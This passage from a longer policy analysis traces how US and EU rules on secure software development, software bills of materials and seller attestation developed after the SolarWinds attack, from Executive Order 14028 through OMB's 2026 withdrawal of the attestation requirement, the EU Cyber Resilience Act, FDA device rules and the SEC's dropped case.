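| (e)(ii), (v) | Evidence of these practices for buyers who ask, and a public summary of risks | SSDF example in which buyers ask suppliers for evidence; no match for the public summary |
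| (e)(iii) | Automated protection of source code | SSDF practices on access to code and review of changes |
| (e)(iv) | Regular checks for vulnerabilities, and repairs | SSDF |
| (e)(vi) | Provenance records, and controls on components and tools | in-toto (2019) for records; SSDF for components |
| (e)(vii), (f) | An SBOM for each product, and a definition of its minimum contents | NTIA documents (2019) |
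| (e)(viii) | A programme for receiving and disclosing reports of flaws | SSDF; an international standard of 2014 |
| (e)(ix) | Attestation that the seller follows secure practices | SSDF supplier example, a forerunner only |
| (e)(x) | Attestation to the integrity and provenance of open-source components, where practicable | No close match; in-toto and reproducible builds offered methods |
| (g)–(j) | A definition and list of critical software, with rules for running it safely | NIST's catalogue for the rules; the definition was new |
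| (k)–(q) | Agencies buy conforming software, with extensions, waivers and new contract terms | None for software development |
| (r) | Minimum standards for testing source code | SSDF testing practices |
| (s)–(w) | Trial consumer labels for connected devices and software | Finnish (2019) and Singaporean (2020) labels for devices |
| (x) | A progress report to the president | None |

The order's drafters acknowledged some of the earlier work they relied on. Clause (c) requires NIST to draw "on existing documents as practicable", and the clauses on labels refer to existing labelling programmes. The deadlines also depended on much of the work already being done. The Commerce Department had 60 days to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM, which would have been hard to meet without the meetings NTIA had been holding since 2018.

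Clauses (k) to (q) turned written practices into requirements, but they did not bind any seller on the day Biden signed the order. NIST had 180 days to publish preliminary guidelines and another 90 to issue guidance on practices. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, then had 30 days to require agencies to apply that guidance to the software they bought. If NIST and the Office used all the time allowed, the requirement would begin on 8 March 2022, 300 days after the signing and 450 days after the SolarWinds disclosure. Changes to the government's general purchasing regulation would take longer, because DHS had a year just to recommend the wording.

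Agencies had less time to improve their own defences. Within 90 days, the budget office was to start requiring them to protect critical software, and within 180 days they had to adopt multi-factor login and encryption or explain in writing why they could not. The order was signed 150 days after disclosure, but it only instructed agencies to act. Even on the order's own schedule, a requirement on sellers would take at least twice as long.

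### Did the incident produce the norm?

SolarWinds may have created the norms in the executive order, or it may have prompted the government to adopt norms that others had already developed. If it created them, we would expect the order's requirements to match the attack closely and have few precedents. If the norms already existed, we would expect most of the requirements to have precedents and some to have little to do with how the attack worked.

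Most of section 4 matches the second description. SBOMs are the clearest case. An SBOM cannot reveal tampering, so it would not have helped SolarWinds find the backdoor or warned any customer. The order much more likely included SBOMs because NTIA's participants had documents ready. Consumer labels for connected devices have even less to do with an attack on a build server. GRC World Forums, summarising Reuters, wrote that the March draft would adopt measures "long sought by security experts".

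The clause on build environments is the main exception. The first item on its list, separate build environments, directly addresses the Orion attack. A year earlier, NIST had declared the subject out of scope in its own framework. In-toto's designers and Debian's volunteers had worked on build security for years, but the US government had not recommended it to software makers. SolarWinds seems to have changed what officials asked for here, as well as how firmly they asked.

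It is harder to say whether the government would have required anything without the attack. Biden took office 38 days after the disclosure, and a new administration might have issued a cybersecurity order anyway. But NTIA had promised not to regulate, the SSDF was voluntary, and federal agencies had largely neglected their own supply chain risks for years. Congress had used the government's buying power more narrowly. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act, signed on 4 December 2020, bars agencies from buying connected devices that do not meet NIST's standards, but it does not cover how companies build software in general. The best-supported conclusion is that SolarWinds led the government to impose requirements, most of whose content came from documents written years earlier.

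The US government blamed Russia and imposed sanctions after both NotPetya and SolarWinds, so treating an attack as foreign aggression does not by itself prevent rules for software makers. SolarWinds differed because federal agencies were among the victims, and because they were customers who could set conditions for the next contract. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

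### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Section 5 of the order created a board to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. It was modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and publishes its findings. Security experts had wanted an equivalent for decades, and according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, Senator Mark Warner argued for such panels after SolarWinds. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told NPR that the FBI enforced the law and CISA worked on defence, so nobody was responsible for finding out what had happened and telling the public.

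The new board was much weaker than its model. It had 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from companies. A DHS official was chair and a Google executive was deputy. The board had no full-time staff, no budget of its own and no power to compel testimony, partly because only Congress can grant such powers or money. Tarah Wheeler, who had co-written a Harvard report on how such a board should work, told ProPublica that the government had adopted none of the report's recommendations.

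The order required the board to review SolarWinds first and report within 90 days, but the board never reviewed it. When the board started work in early 2022, DHS assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j to review instead. Millions of computers used Log4j, a software component, and in July the board published 19 recommendations on the flaw. Its chair, Robert Silvers, said that Log4j was more urgent and that others had already studied SolarWinds closely.

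This argument was reasonable for the Orion build, which CrowdStrike and SolarWinds had described in detail, but poor for the rest of the attack. The intruders had also used a flaw in a Microsoft product, and ProPublica reported that Microsoft had long known about it and declined to fix it. No public government review examined this. Senator Ron Wyden suspected another motive, that a review would have had to document negligence by the government, whose officials held a majority on the board. DHS denied that a SolarWinds review would have revealed Microsoft's problems in time to stop the next major attack, and neither side can prove its case.

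GAO, the congressional auditor, initially found that the board had not carried out the order's instruction to review SolarWinds, and drafted a recommendation that it do so. DHS objected that the Log4j report and earlier government studies had met the instruction's intent, and that the 90-day deadline had been "unachievable". GAO then recorded the task as fully implemented, although the board had never reviewed SolarWinds. It counted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and a secret White House review that GAO had not seen.

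The board did better with its third case, a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. In its report, the board blamed a "cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and said the intrusion should never have happened. Microsoft agreed to carry out all the board's recommendations. Its president, Brad Smith, objected to having competitors on the board, although the Google executive and two other members from companies had recused themselves from that review. He also warned that other companies might not cooperate as Microsoft had. This was a real risk because the board could not compel anyone to cooperate.

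The board existed under an executive order and an official chose its members, so another official could dismiss them. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His stated aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The board had recently begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked nine US telecommunications companies. A former member, Katie Moussouris, said any successors would probably have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

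In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed new boards that would also cover AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a board with technical staff, the power to subpoena witnesses and five Senate-confirmed members serving fixed terms (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

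## How did the order become a condition of sale, and why was that dropped?

Executive Order 14028 gave officials at most 300 days to make secure development a condition of selling software to the US government, but they took more than three years. The first deadline for federal agencies to collect signed statements from sellers was in June 2024, three and a half years after the SolarWinds disclosure. The White House withdrew the requirement in January 2026, less than 20 months later.

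### Guidance that bound nobody

The work on SBOMs was finished first. The Commerce Department published NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) on 12 July 2021, the day after the order's Sunday deadline. The document lists seven pieces of information that an SBOM should contain. Five describe each component: its producer, name, version, identifying codes and relationship to other components. The other two record who compiled the list and when. The document defined an SBOM, but no company had to produce one.

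NIST also met its deadline. In February 2022 it published version 1.1 of the SSDF, along with short guidance for agencies on buying software. The new version added a practice, missing from the 2020 version, for protecting the environments where developers write and build software. About 14 months after SolarWinds, the government's written norm covered the kind of system the attackers had used, but it was still voluntary.

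On 14 September 2022, about six months after the order's deadline, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to apply NIST's guidance.

### The two memoranda

OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), its first memorandum, known as M-22-18, required agencies to use only software whose producers could attest that they followed NIST's practices. The memorandum bound agencies, so it reached companies only through their customers' demands. A company that wanted to keep its federal customers had to fill in a standard form giving its name, listing the products concerned and stating that it followed the practices. If it could not attest to one of the practices, it had to say which, explain what it did instead and submit a plan for catching up. The agency could then go on using the product if it found these documents satisfactory. A company could submit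 an assessment by an approved outside firm instead of its own statement.

The rule covered software developed after 14 September 2022, and older software once it had a major new version. OMB gave the example of a move from version 2.5 to 3.0. Sellers choose their own version numbers, so a seller could keep an older installed program outside the rule by calling its next release 2.6. The rule covered continuously updated cloud services whatever their version number.

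The executive order had called for an SBOM for each product, but OMB's memo M-22-18 let each agency decide whether to ask for one. SBOMs therefore never became a general condition of sale, even while the memo was in force.

Agencies were to collect statements for critical software by 11 June 2023 and for everything else by 14 September 2023. They could not do so without the form, which CISA was supposed to have ready for official clearance by 12 January 2023. CISA did not publish the first draft until 27 April. On 9 June, two days before the first deadline, OMB postponed both deadlines in a second memorandum, M-23-16. It gave agencies three months from the form's approval to collect statements for critical software and six months for the rest. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Executive Order 14028 Update* attributes the delay to the unfinished form.

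The second memorandum, OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), also narrowed the rule. Agencies no longer had to seek statements for free commercial software such as web browsers, because users cannot negotiate with the producer. They also did not need statements from the makers of components inside a product. OMB reasoned that the company selling the finished product was best placed to secure it and should answer for the outside code it chose to include.

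OMB in effect gave an official answer to the argument over event-stream. Under its rule, Dominic Tarr would not have had to sign anything, but a company that built his module into a product and sold it to an agency would have had to vouch for how it handled such modules.

M-23-16 was stricter in one respect. An agency that accepted a seller's plan for catching up now also had to ask OMB for an extension. An agency that didn't ask, or that found the plan unsatisfactory, had to stop using the software.

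### What sellers signed

Part of the remaining delay came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which required CISA to invite public comments on the form twice before OMB could approve it. The first round brought 110 comments, and CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) lists the changes that followed. Several made signing less risky. CISA added "To the best of my knowledge" after "I attest" and asked for a "good-faith effort" to keep sources of code trustworthy. It also clarified that either the chief executive or the chief operating officer could sign. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, the final version let the chief executive appoint someone else to sign and narrowed the seller's duty to notify agencies after signing.

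CISA and OMB released the final form on 11 March 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software Developments* (2024), a seller had to affirm that it followed minimum practices drawn from the SSDF. It had to secure the environments where it developed and built its software, with measures including multi-factor login, separation between environments and monitoring of access. It also had to try to keep its code sources trustworthy and maintain provenance records for both its own code and outside components. The seller had to check for vulnerabilities before each release and give outsiders a way to report them.

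The practices for build environments fit the Orion attack well, but a signature might not have stopped it. SolarWinds did not know that intruders were in its build system, so an executive there could have honestly signed a statement limited to the best of his or her knowledge. The form could have helped only if the prospect of signing it had led someone to inspect the build servers first.

The deadlines ran from OMB's formal approval of the form. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) gives 8 June 2024 as the deadline for critical software, so the deadline for other software fell in early September.

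| Step | Date | Days after the SolarWinds disclosure | Whom it bound | What sellers had to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM minimum elements | 12 July 2021 | 211 | Nobody | Nothing |
| SSDF 1.1 | February 2022 | About 420 | Nobody | Nothing |
| M-22-18 | 14 September 2022 | 640 | Agencies | A statement that they follow NIST's practices, due in 2023 |
| M-23-16 | 9 June 2023 | 908 | Agencies | The same statement, due after approval of the form |
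| Final form | 11 March 2024 | 1,184 | Agencies | The form, within three or six months of its approval |
| Deadline for critical software | 8 June 2024 | 1,273 | Agencies | The form |
| Deadline for other software | Early September 2024 | About 1,365 | Agencies | The form |
| M-26-05 (withdrawal) | 23 January 2026 | 1,867 | Agencies | Nothing, unless an agency asks |

The government finished writing the norm after about 420 days. It then took twice as long to turn it into a form to be signed, and most of that time went on OMB's first memorandum, which was late, and CISA's form.

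### How many sellers filed, and was anyone penalised?

Only estimates of the number of sellers are public. In April 2023 CISA expected 2,689 first-time forms a year from companies that sold to its parent department, Homeland Security, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*. By November its estimate covered the whole government, with 16,688 sellers each filing about three forms and spending three hours and 20 minutes on an initial filing.

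CISA also expected 14,105 sellers to draw up a plan for adopting practices they did not yet follow. If these were among the 16,688, officials expected about five in six sellers to fall short of at least one practice on the form. Agencies produce such figures to satisfy the paperwork law, and nobody had surveyed the sellers. The assumption is still remarkable, because NIST had collected the practices from existing industry documents on the grounds that they were well established.

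Neither CISA nor OMB appears to have published how many forms sellers filed. CISA opened an online repository for the forms on 18 March 2024 and announced it in *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). The repository's entry in the government's data catalogue, *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, lists its contents as non-public.

A count of the forms in CISA's repository would probably be too low anyway, because agencies gave conflicting instructions. The Department of Transportation told sellers to send their forms to the department, not to CISA. NASA SEWP, a programme through which agencies buy technology, told agencies that they had to put the forms in the repository. OMB planned to start collecting figures by June 2024 on extensions, waivers and products that fell short, but it does not seem to have released any.

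No penalty against a seller over the form seems to be public either. Prosecutors could already charge a seller who lied on it, because knowingly making a false statement to the government is a federal crime. The only sanction in the memoranda was losing the agency as a customer, and there is no public record of an agency giving up a product for this reason. The norm was written down and required from mid-2024, but without filing figures or checks, nobody outside the government can say how far sellers followed it.

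### A plan to check the forms

Officials in the Biden administration doubted that software providers' signed statements could be trusted without checks. On 16 January 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, the White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). It states that some providers commit to good practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software".

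The new order would have made lying or carelessness much riskier for sellers. They would have had to send CISA supporting evidence with their statements, and a list of the civilian agencies that used their software. CISA would have checked every statement for completeness and tested a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results with the sellers' names, and the order encouraged the director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

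All of this depended on a change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for purchases. OMB had announced in 2022 that the council in charge of the regulation planned a rule on the form. *OMB Approves Final CISA Secure Software Attestation Common Form* (2024), a post from the law firm Covington on Inside Government Contracts, reported that in March 2024 a draft seemed close to completion but was still unreleased. Biden's January order set a new timetable, under which the council would have acted by about mid-June 2025.

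On 6 June 2025, Trump stopped the plan with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025), which deleted the whole passage on evidence, checks and published results. The order kept some of the work on guidance, including a requirement that NIST publish a preliminary update to the SSDF by 1 December 2025, but OMB no longer had to add the updated practices to what sellers signed. *Trump's New Cyber Executive Order Preserves Many Cyber Initiatives*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, likewise found that the order cut back the use of federal purchasing to improve software but left many other provisions alone.

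Trump's order left M-22-18 in force, so agencies had to keep collecting the forms for another seven and a half months. CISA, however, no longer had a mandate to check them.

### The withdrawal

On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda. Their replacement, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), is less than two pages long. It ended the requirement that agencies obtain a statement before using a product, along with the deadlines, extensions and waivers. Agencies may still ask for nearly everything they could ask for before.

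| | Under M-22-18 and M-23-16 | Since 23 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's signed statement | Agencies had to collect it | Agencies may ask for it and may use the same form |
| SBOM | Agencies could ask for one | Agencies may require one on request in a contract; a cloud company's must cover the live service |
| SSDF | Agencies had to apply it to the software they used | One of several documents agencies may consult |
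| Seller falls short | Plan for catching up, and OMB's consent | Each agency decides |
| Inventory | Software covered by the rule | All software and hardware |

Neither Trump in June 2025 nor Vought afterwards revoked Executive Order 14028, so its clause requiring OMB to make agencies comply with NIST's guidance remained in force after OMB withdrew the memoranda that implemented it.

OMB said it dropped the requirement because M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It also argued that the rule had distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and had failed to address insecure hardware. The head of each agency was responsible for its network, and OMB believed no single method could suit every agency.

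The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had used almost the same phrase about accounting in June 2025 to criticize the plan for checking the forms, which the Biden administration had introduced "just days before" Trump took office. OMB later applied the phrase to the older and much lighter duty to sign a form. The criticism may also be true of that duty, but OMB did not publish any evidence on how the form had worked.

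SAFECode, the trade association that had worked with NIST on the original framework, "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the SSDF already and only had to say so. Its main complaint, the opposite of OMB's, was that the form covered only some of the SSDF's practices. SAFECode also liked that a seller could prepare one statement for the whole government, and that agencies did not have to use scarce experts to write their own requirements. It feared that companies would now spend time on different documents for each agency instead of on better software.

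SAFECode has an interest in a single form because its members include large software companies, which tend to have mature programmes and many federal customers. A company with two engineers and one agency as a customer might not favour it. CISA estimated that most sellers would need a plan for catching up, which suggests that many were in a weaker position than SAFECode's members.

The official figures nevertheless support SAFECode on the cost of the paperwork. CISA put the total cost to the public at about $13.3 million, or roughly $800 per seller, and almost half of the hours were for the plans. This estimate leaves out what companies would spend on lawyers and on changing how they worked. Those changes could be expensive for a company that had never separated its build servers from the rest of its network. But the rule was meant to make companies do such things, so it is odd to call the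 cost of doing them "accounting".

"Unproven" is a fairer criticism, because nobody has published evidence that the form made software safer. But the rule had been in force for less than 20 months, and the administration had cancelled the plan to test whether the statements were true.

The argument about tailored requirements is weaker. M-22-18 set a minimum, and agencies could already demand an SBOM or an outside assessment for products they considered risky. OMB was right that the old rule did not cover hardware, but it could have added hardware without dropping the rest.

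The legal form of the rule made it easy to withdraw. The government never finished adding it to the purchasing regulation, where repeal would normally have required another round of public notice and comment. The rule rested instead on a memorandum from the budget director, which a later director could cancel. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a similar weakness, and both the rule and the board were gone within about a year of the change of president.

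### Since January 2026

Lawyers who advise government contractors mostly told them to wait and see. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes a shift from uniform requirements to "a decentralized, agency-specific approach" whose effect was still uncertain. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) calls the withdrawal one of the few cybersecurity issues on which the two administrations differed. It advises companies not to treat the change as permission to neglect security, because an agency may still ask for the old form or an SBOM. OMB does not seem to have issued a new government-wide requirement. None of the next seven memoranda on the White House's list, the last dated 17 April 2026, has a title about software security.

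Work on guidance continued, and in late July CISA published advice for agencies on using open-source software. It covers patching, risk assessment and responsible participation in open-source projects (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). Biden's January 2025 order had asked for recommendations on nearly the same subjects by May 2025, so this part of the order seems to have survived, though the advice came more than 14 months late.

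On 29 July 2026, CISA also replaced the 2021 definition of an SBOM with its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies co-wrote it, and CISA took account of more than 90 public comments, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*. The new version adds ten pieces of information to the original seven.

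Two of the additions address an old limitation of SBOMs by requiring a checksum for each component and the name of the method used to compute it. A buyer can now detect that a component has been swapped for an altered copy by comparing its checksum with the one in the SBOM. This check would not have exposed the event-stream attack, because the malicious version was the one the maintainer had officially published.

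CISA stressed that the elements "do not create new requirements". The US definition of an SBOM is now more detailed than ever, but no general federal rule requires sellers to provide one. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does require manufacturers to include an SBOM in their products' technical documentation.

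## What did other regulators require?

M-22-18 affected software companies only if they sold to American agencies. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to almost every product sold in the EU that contains software, from baby monitors to operating systems. In the United States, Congress made an SBOM a condition of approval for connected medical devices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security.

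### Why the EU wrote a law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) appeared on 15 September 2022, a day after M-22-18. It cites two major attacks. One was the WannaCry ransomware, which spread through a Windows flaw in 2017. In the other, criminals used Kaseya's network administration software to reach more than 1,000 companies, and a Swedish supermarket chain had to close all 500 of its shops. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), published with the proposal, adds the Log4j flaw, the Pegasus spyware and SolarWinds.

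The SolarWinds, Kaseya and Log4j incidents cannot have started the EU's work on a law. Its national governments had called for one on 2 December 2020, 11 days before FireEye disclosed the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software, the first of the three incidents. WannaCry happened early enough to have influenced that call, but it was not a supply chain attack.

The later attacks may have led to a broader law, though this is an inference from the timing. The governments' December 2020 statement was about connected devices, but the 2022 proposal also covered software sold on its own, which the Commission said attackers increasingly targeted.

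The Commission's main argument was economic and did not depend on any incident. Users pay for most of the damage from insecure products, while manufacturers would have to pay to make them secure. One study in the impact assessment puts that cost at 19% or more of development costs. Buyers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one, so a careful manufacturer cannot charge more. If this is right, voluntary documents like the first SSDF were unlikely to change much by themselves. The opening recitals of the final law, which give its reasons, describe the same problems and name no attack.

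### What manufacturers must do

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, signed the Act on 23 October 2024. The European Commission had planned to give companies one year to prepare for reporting and two years for everything else, according to its *New EU cybersecurity rules ensure more secure hardware and software products* (2022). The final law gives them 21 months for reporting and three years for the rest. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, almost exactly seven years after the SolarWinds disclosure.

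From then on, manufacturers may not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must assess its risks, ship it with secure default settings and fix flaws for as long as people can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. They must also draw up an SBOM.

Most manufacturers will be able to declare for themselves that a product complies, much as American sellers did on CISA's form. But European authorities can check by demanding the technical documents or buying products under a cover identity, and they can order a recall. Fines for breaking the main rules go up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also requires a stricter assessment for products it lists as "important", such as network management systems, which would seem to include Orion.

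The SBOM has to cover only "the top-level dependencies", meaning the components that the manufacturer's own code uses directly, and the manufacturer does not have to share it with customers. Copay received event-stream through two other components, so an SBOM that met only this minimum would not have included it.

The Act's essential requirements are also less specific than the American order's clause on separate build environments. They require companies to design, develop and produce products with security that suits the risks. A manufacturer might conclude from its risk assessment that it should isolate its build servers, and technical standards may state this explicitly. But the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November 2026, less than 13 months before companies must comply.

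### How reporting has begun

The reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) that companies file once, on a platform it runs, which passes the report to the national response teams concerned. The platform was working by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

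An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product, as the Orion attack did. But the 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, and SolarWinds did not notice its intruders for more than a year. The rule would have brought European authorities into the response quickly, but it would not have exposed the attack sooner.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's guide, *CRA reporting obligations*, notes that manufacturers must also report on products they sold before the Act applied, even if they no longer support them.

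Neither ENISA nor the Commission seems to have published the number of reports. The Act gives both until September 2028 to produce their first assessments, so outsiders may have to wait two years to learn whether manufacturers are complying.

The EU has not moved the 2027 date. A July correction in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) concerned the German text. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), published on 7 December 2026, still gave December 2027 as the date for the main duties.

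### Who answers for open-source code

The Act puts no duties on unpaid maintainers, so Dominic Tarr would have had none under it. It covers open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially, and accepting donations without seeking a profit does not count as commercial supply. The Act also does not make a registry responsible for packages just because it hosts them.

The Act creates a new category, "open-source software stewards", for foundations and companies that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but they are exempt from fines.

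The EU puts most of the responsibility on the company that builds open-source code into a product it sells. OMB had reached a similar answer in 2023, but the EU also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell whoever maintains it and to share the code for any fix it has written. This provides some of the shared upkeep that Tarr wanted.

Manufacturers must also exercise "due diligence" when they choose components. The recitals suggest checking whether a component gets regular security updates and whether a public database lists flaws in it, or running extra tests. The database check would have found nothing wrong with event-stream in October 2018, because nobody had yet discovered the malicious code. Tests might also have missed the code, since it did nothing outside Copay.

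### SBOMs for medical devices

Congress took a much narrower approach in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the law on food, drugs and medical devices. The section covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Anyone who asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell one must show how they will keep it secure and provide patches. They must also supply an SBOM that includes "commercial, open-source, and off-the-shelf software components", according to the summary in JD Supra's *FDA Issues Implementation Guidance*.

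The section took effect on 29 March 2023. The next day, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) announced that the agency would generally not turn an application away just because this information was missing until 1 October 2023. From then on, it could refuse to begin reviewing such an application. That was about nine months after Congress acted, whereas the first deadline under M-22-18 came almost 21 months after OMB issued the memo. The FDA had the advantage of already reviewing these devices before they went on sale, so it only had to add a document to an existing application.

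The FDA allowed some gaps in the software bill of materials (SBOM). RAPS's *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a manufacturer who cannot supply some of the information should explain why.

The FDA does not seem to publish how many applications it refuses for lack of an SBOM, so it is hard to tell how strictly it applies the rule. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Deficiencies* (2026) estimates that a formal query about cybersecurity delays clearance by 8 to 12 weeks. This estimate is unofficial, but even half that delay would give a manufacturer a good reason to have the SBOM ready.

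Section 524B is also hard to connect to a particular incident. In its notice, the FDA presents its policy as a way to carry out the new law. Long preparation explains the requirement at least as well as any attack does, since the agency had issued cybersecurity guidance for devices in 2014 and 2016, and the healthcare sector had tried out SBOMs in NTIA's project before the SolarWinds attack became public.

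### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The SEC's lawsuit was clearly about the Orion attack from the start. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023, almost three years after the attack was disclosed. The amended complaint of February 2024, quoted in a case record at NYU Law, alleged that "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" culminated in a massive cyberattack, and that the defendants misled investors about those deficiencies.

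On 18 July 2024 the court threw out most of the case. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* sets out what the judge decided:

| SEC's claim | Ruling |
|---|---|
| SolarWinds' "Security Statement", which described its practices, was fraudulent | Could proceed |
| Other public statements before the attack were fraudulent | Dismissed as too vague and promotional |
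| The company's December 2020 announcements about the attack misled investors | Dismissed |
| Poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls | Dismissed |
| The company's procedures for deciding what to disclose were inadequate | Dismissed |

The claim about accounting controls mattered most for other software companies. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have such controls, and if the rules had covered cybersecurity, the SEC could have penalised a listed company for weak security itself. Without that claim, the case was only about whether SolarWinds had told the truth. The Security Statement was in effect a voluntary self-attestation, so the surviving claim was still a warning to anyone who signs such a statement carelessly. But the judge decided only that the allegations were strong enough to proceed, and no court ever ruled on whether they were true.

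The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but no settlement followed. On 20 November the SEC dropped the whole case and cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the court papers do not address what had changed since July.

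The change of presidency in January 2025 may not explain the withdrawal. The court had already left the SEC with only a small part of its case, and the SEC might also have settled or given up under the old administration.

### Do laws last longer than memoranda?

| Measure | Legal form | Incidents officials named | Sellers had to comply from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's form | Budget office memorandum | SolarWinds, for the order behind it | June 2024 | Withdrawn in January 2026 |
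| Cyber Resilience Act | EU regulation | WannaCry, Kaseya, SolarWinds and others | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for the rest | In force, dates unchanged |
| Section 524B | Act of Congress | None identified | March 2023, with refusals from October 2023 | In force |
| SEC v. SolarWinds | Lawsuit under existing law | SolarWinds | No new duty | Dropped in November 2025 |

A law probably survives a change of government better than a memorandum, but the evidence is thin. The most useful comparison is between the two American requirements, which both dated from the Biden administration. On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew its memoranda, and 11 days later the FDA reissued its guidance for device makers with the SBOM still compulsory, according to *FDA finalizes 2026 premarket cybersecurity guidance* (2026) by Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells help with premarket applications. The FDA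 could not have withdrawn section 524B in the same way, because only Congress can repeal it.

The two rules also differed in other ways. Section 524B covers one industry, whose products can injure patients and which was already used to seeking permission before selling them. The Trump administration might have kept such a rule even if it had rested on a memorandum. Two cases, one rule that survived and one that was withdrawn, are too few to separate the effect of legal form from the effects of these other differences.

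The Cyber Resilience Act adds little evidence so far, because its costliest duties have not begun and companies still have a year to lobby for a delay. The European Parliament showed that it will reopen a law when it adopted changes to the EU's AI Act in June 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes those changes as mostly cosmetic and says they did little except gain time. Changing a law this way takes a public vote, so it is slower and more visible than withdrawing a memorandum, but it can still postpone the duties that matter most.

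A law may have little effect if officials stop using it, even if the law itself doesn't change. The SEC's case against SolarWinds ended without any change to the securities laws. The FDA could likewise start accepting more excuses for incomplete SBOMs, and outsiders might not notice because the agency does not seem to publish its refusals.

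## How did open-source foundations and package registries respond?

Package registries can refuse uploads without a vote or public consultation, though they cannot fine anyone. Open-source foundations have less power, but they can publish standards, offer free tools and raise money. The foundations responded first, within months of the SolarWinds disclosure. The two largest registries, npm and PyPI, began requiring developers to follow long-standing security advice a little later.

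### SLSA

Google published Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, on 16 June 2021, 185 days after the SolarWinds disclosure and 35 days after the executive order. SLSA grades how well a build is protected and documented. The idea was older than the attack, as Google had already spent more than eight years running an internal check called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg runs programs on Google's servers, and the check can block a program unless a second person reviewed its code and a trusted system built it. Google designed the check mainly to stop a rogue employee from reaching users' data.

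SLSA turned this practice into a series of levels that other developers could work through. The first version had four levels, each including the requirements of those below it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in August 2020 and technology companies fund, now maintains SLSA.

| Level (2021) | What it required | SolarWinds | Codecov |
|---|---|---|---|
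| 1 | An automated build that produces provenance | No help | Little help, because an attacker could replace an unsigned record |
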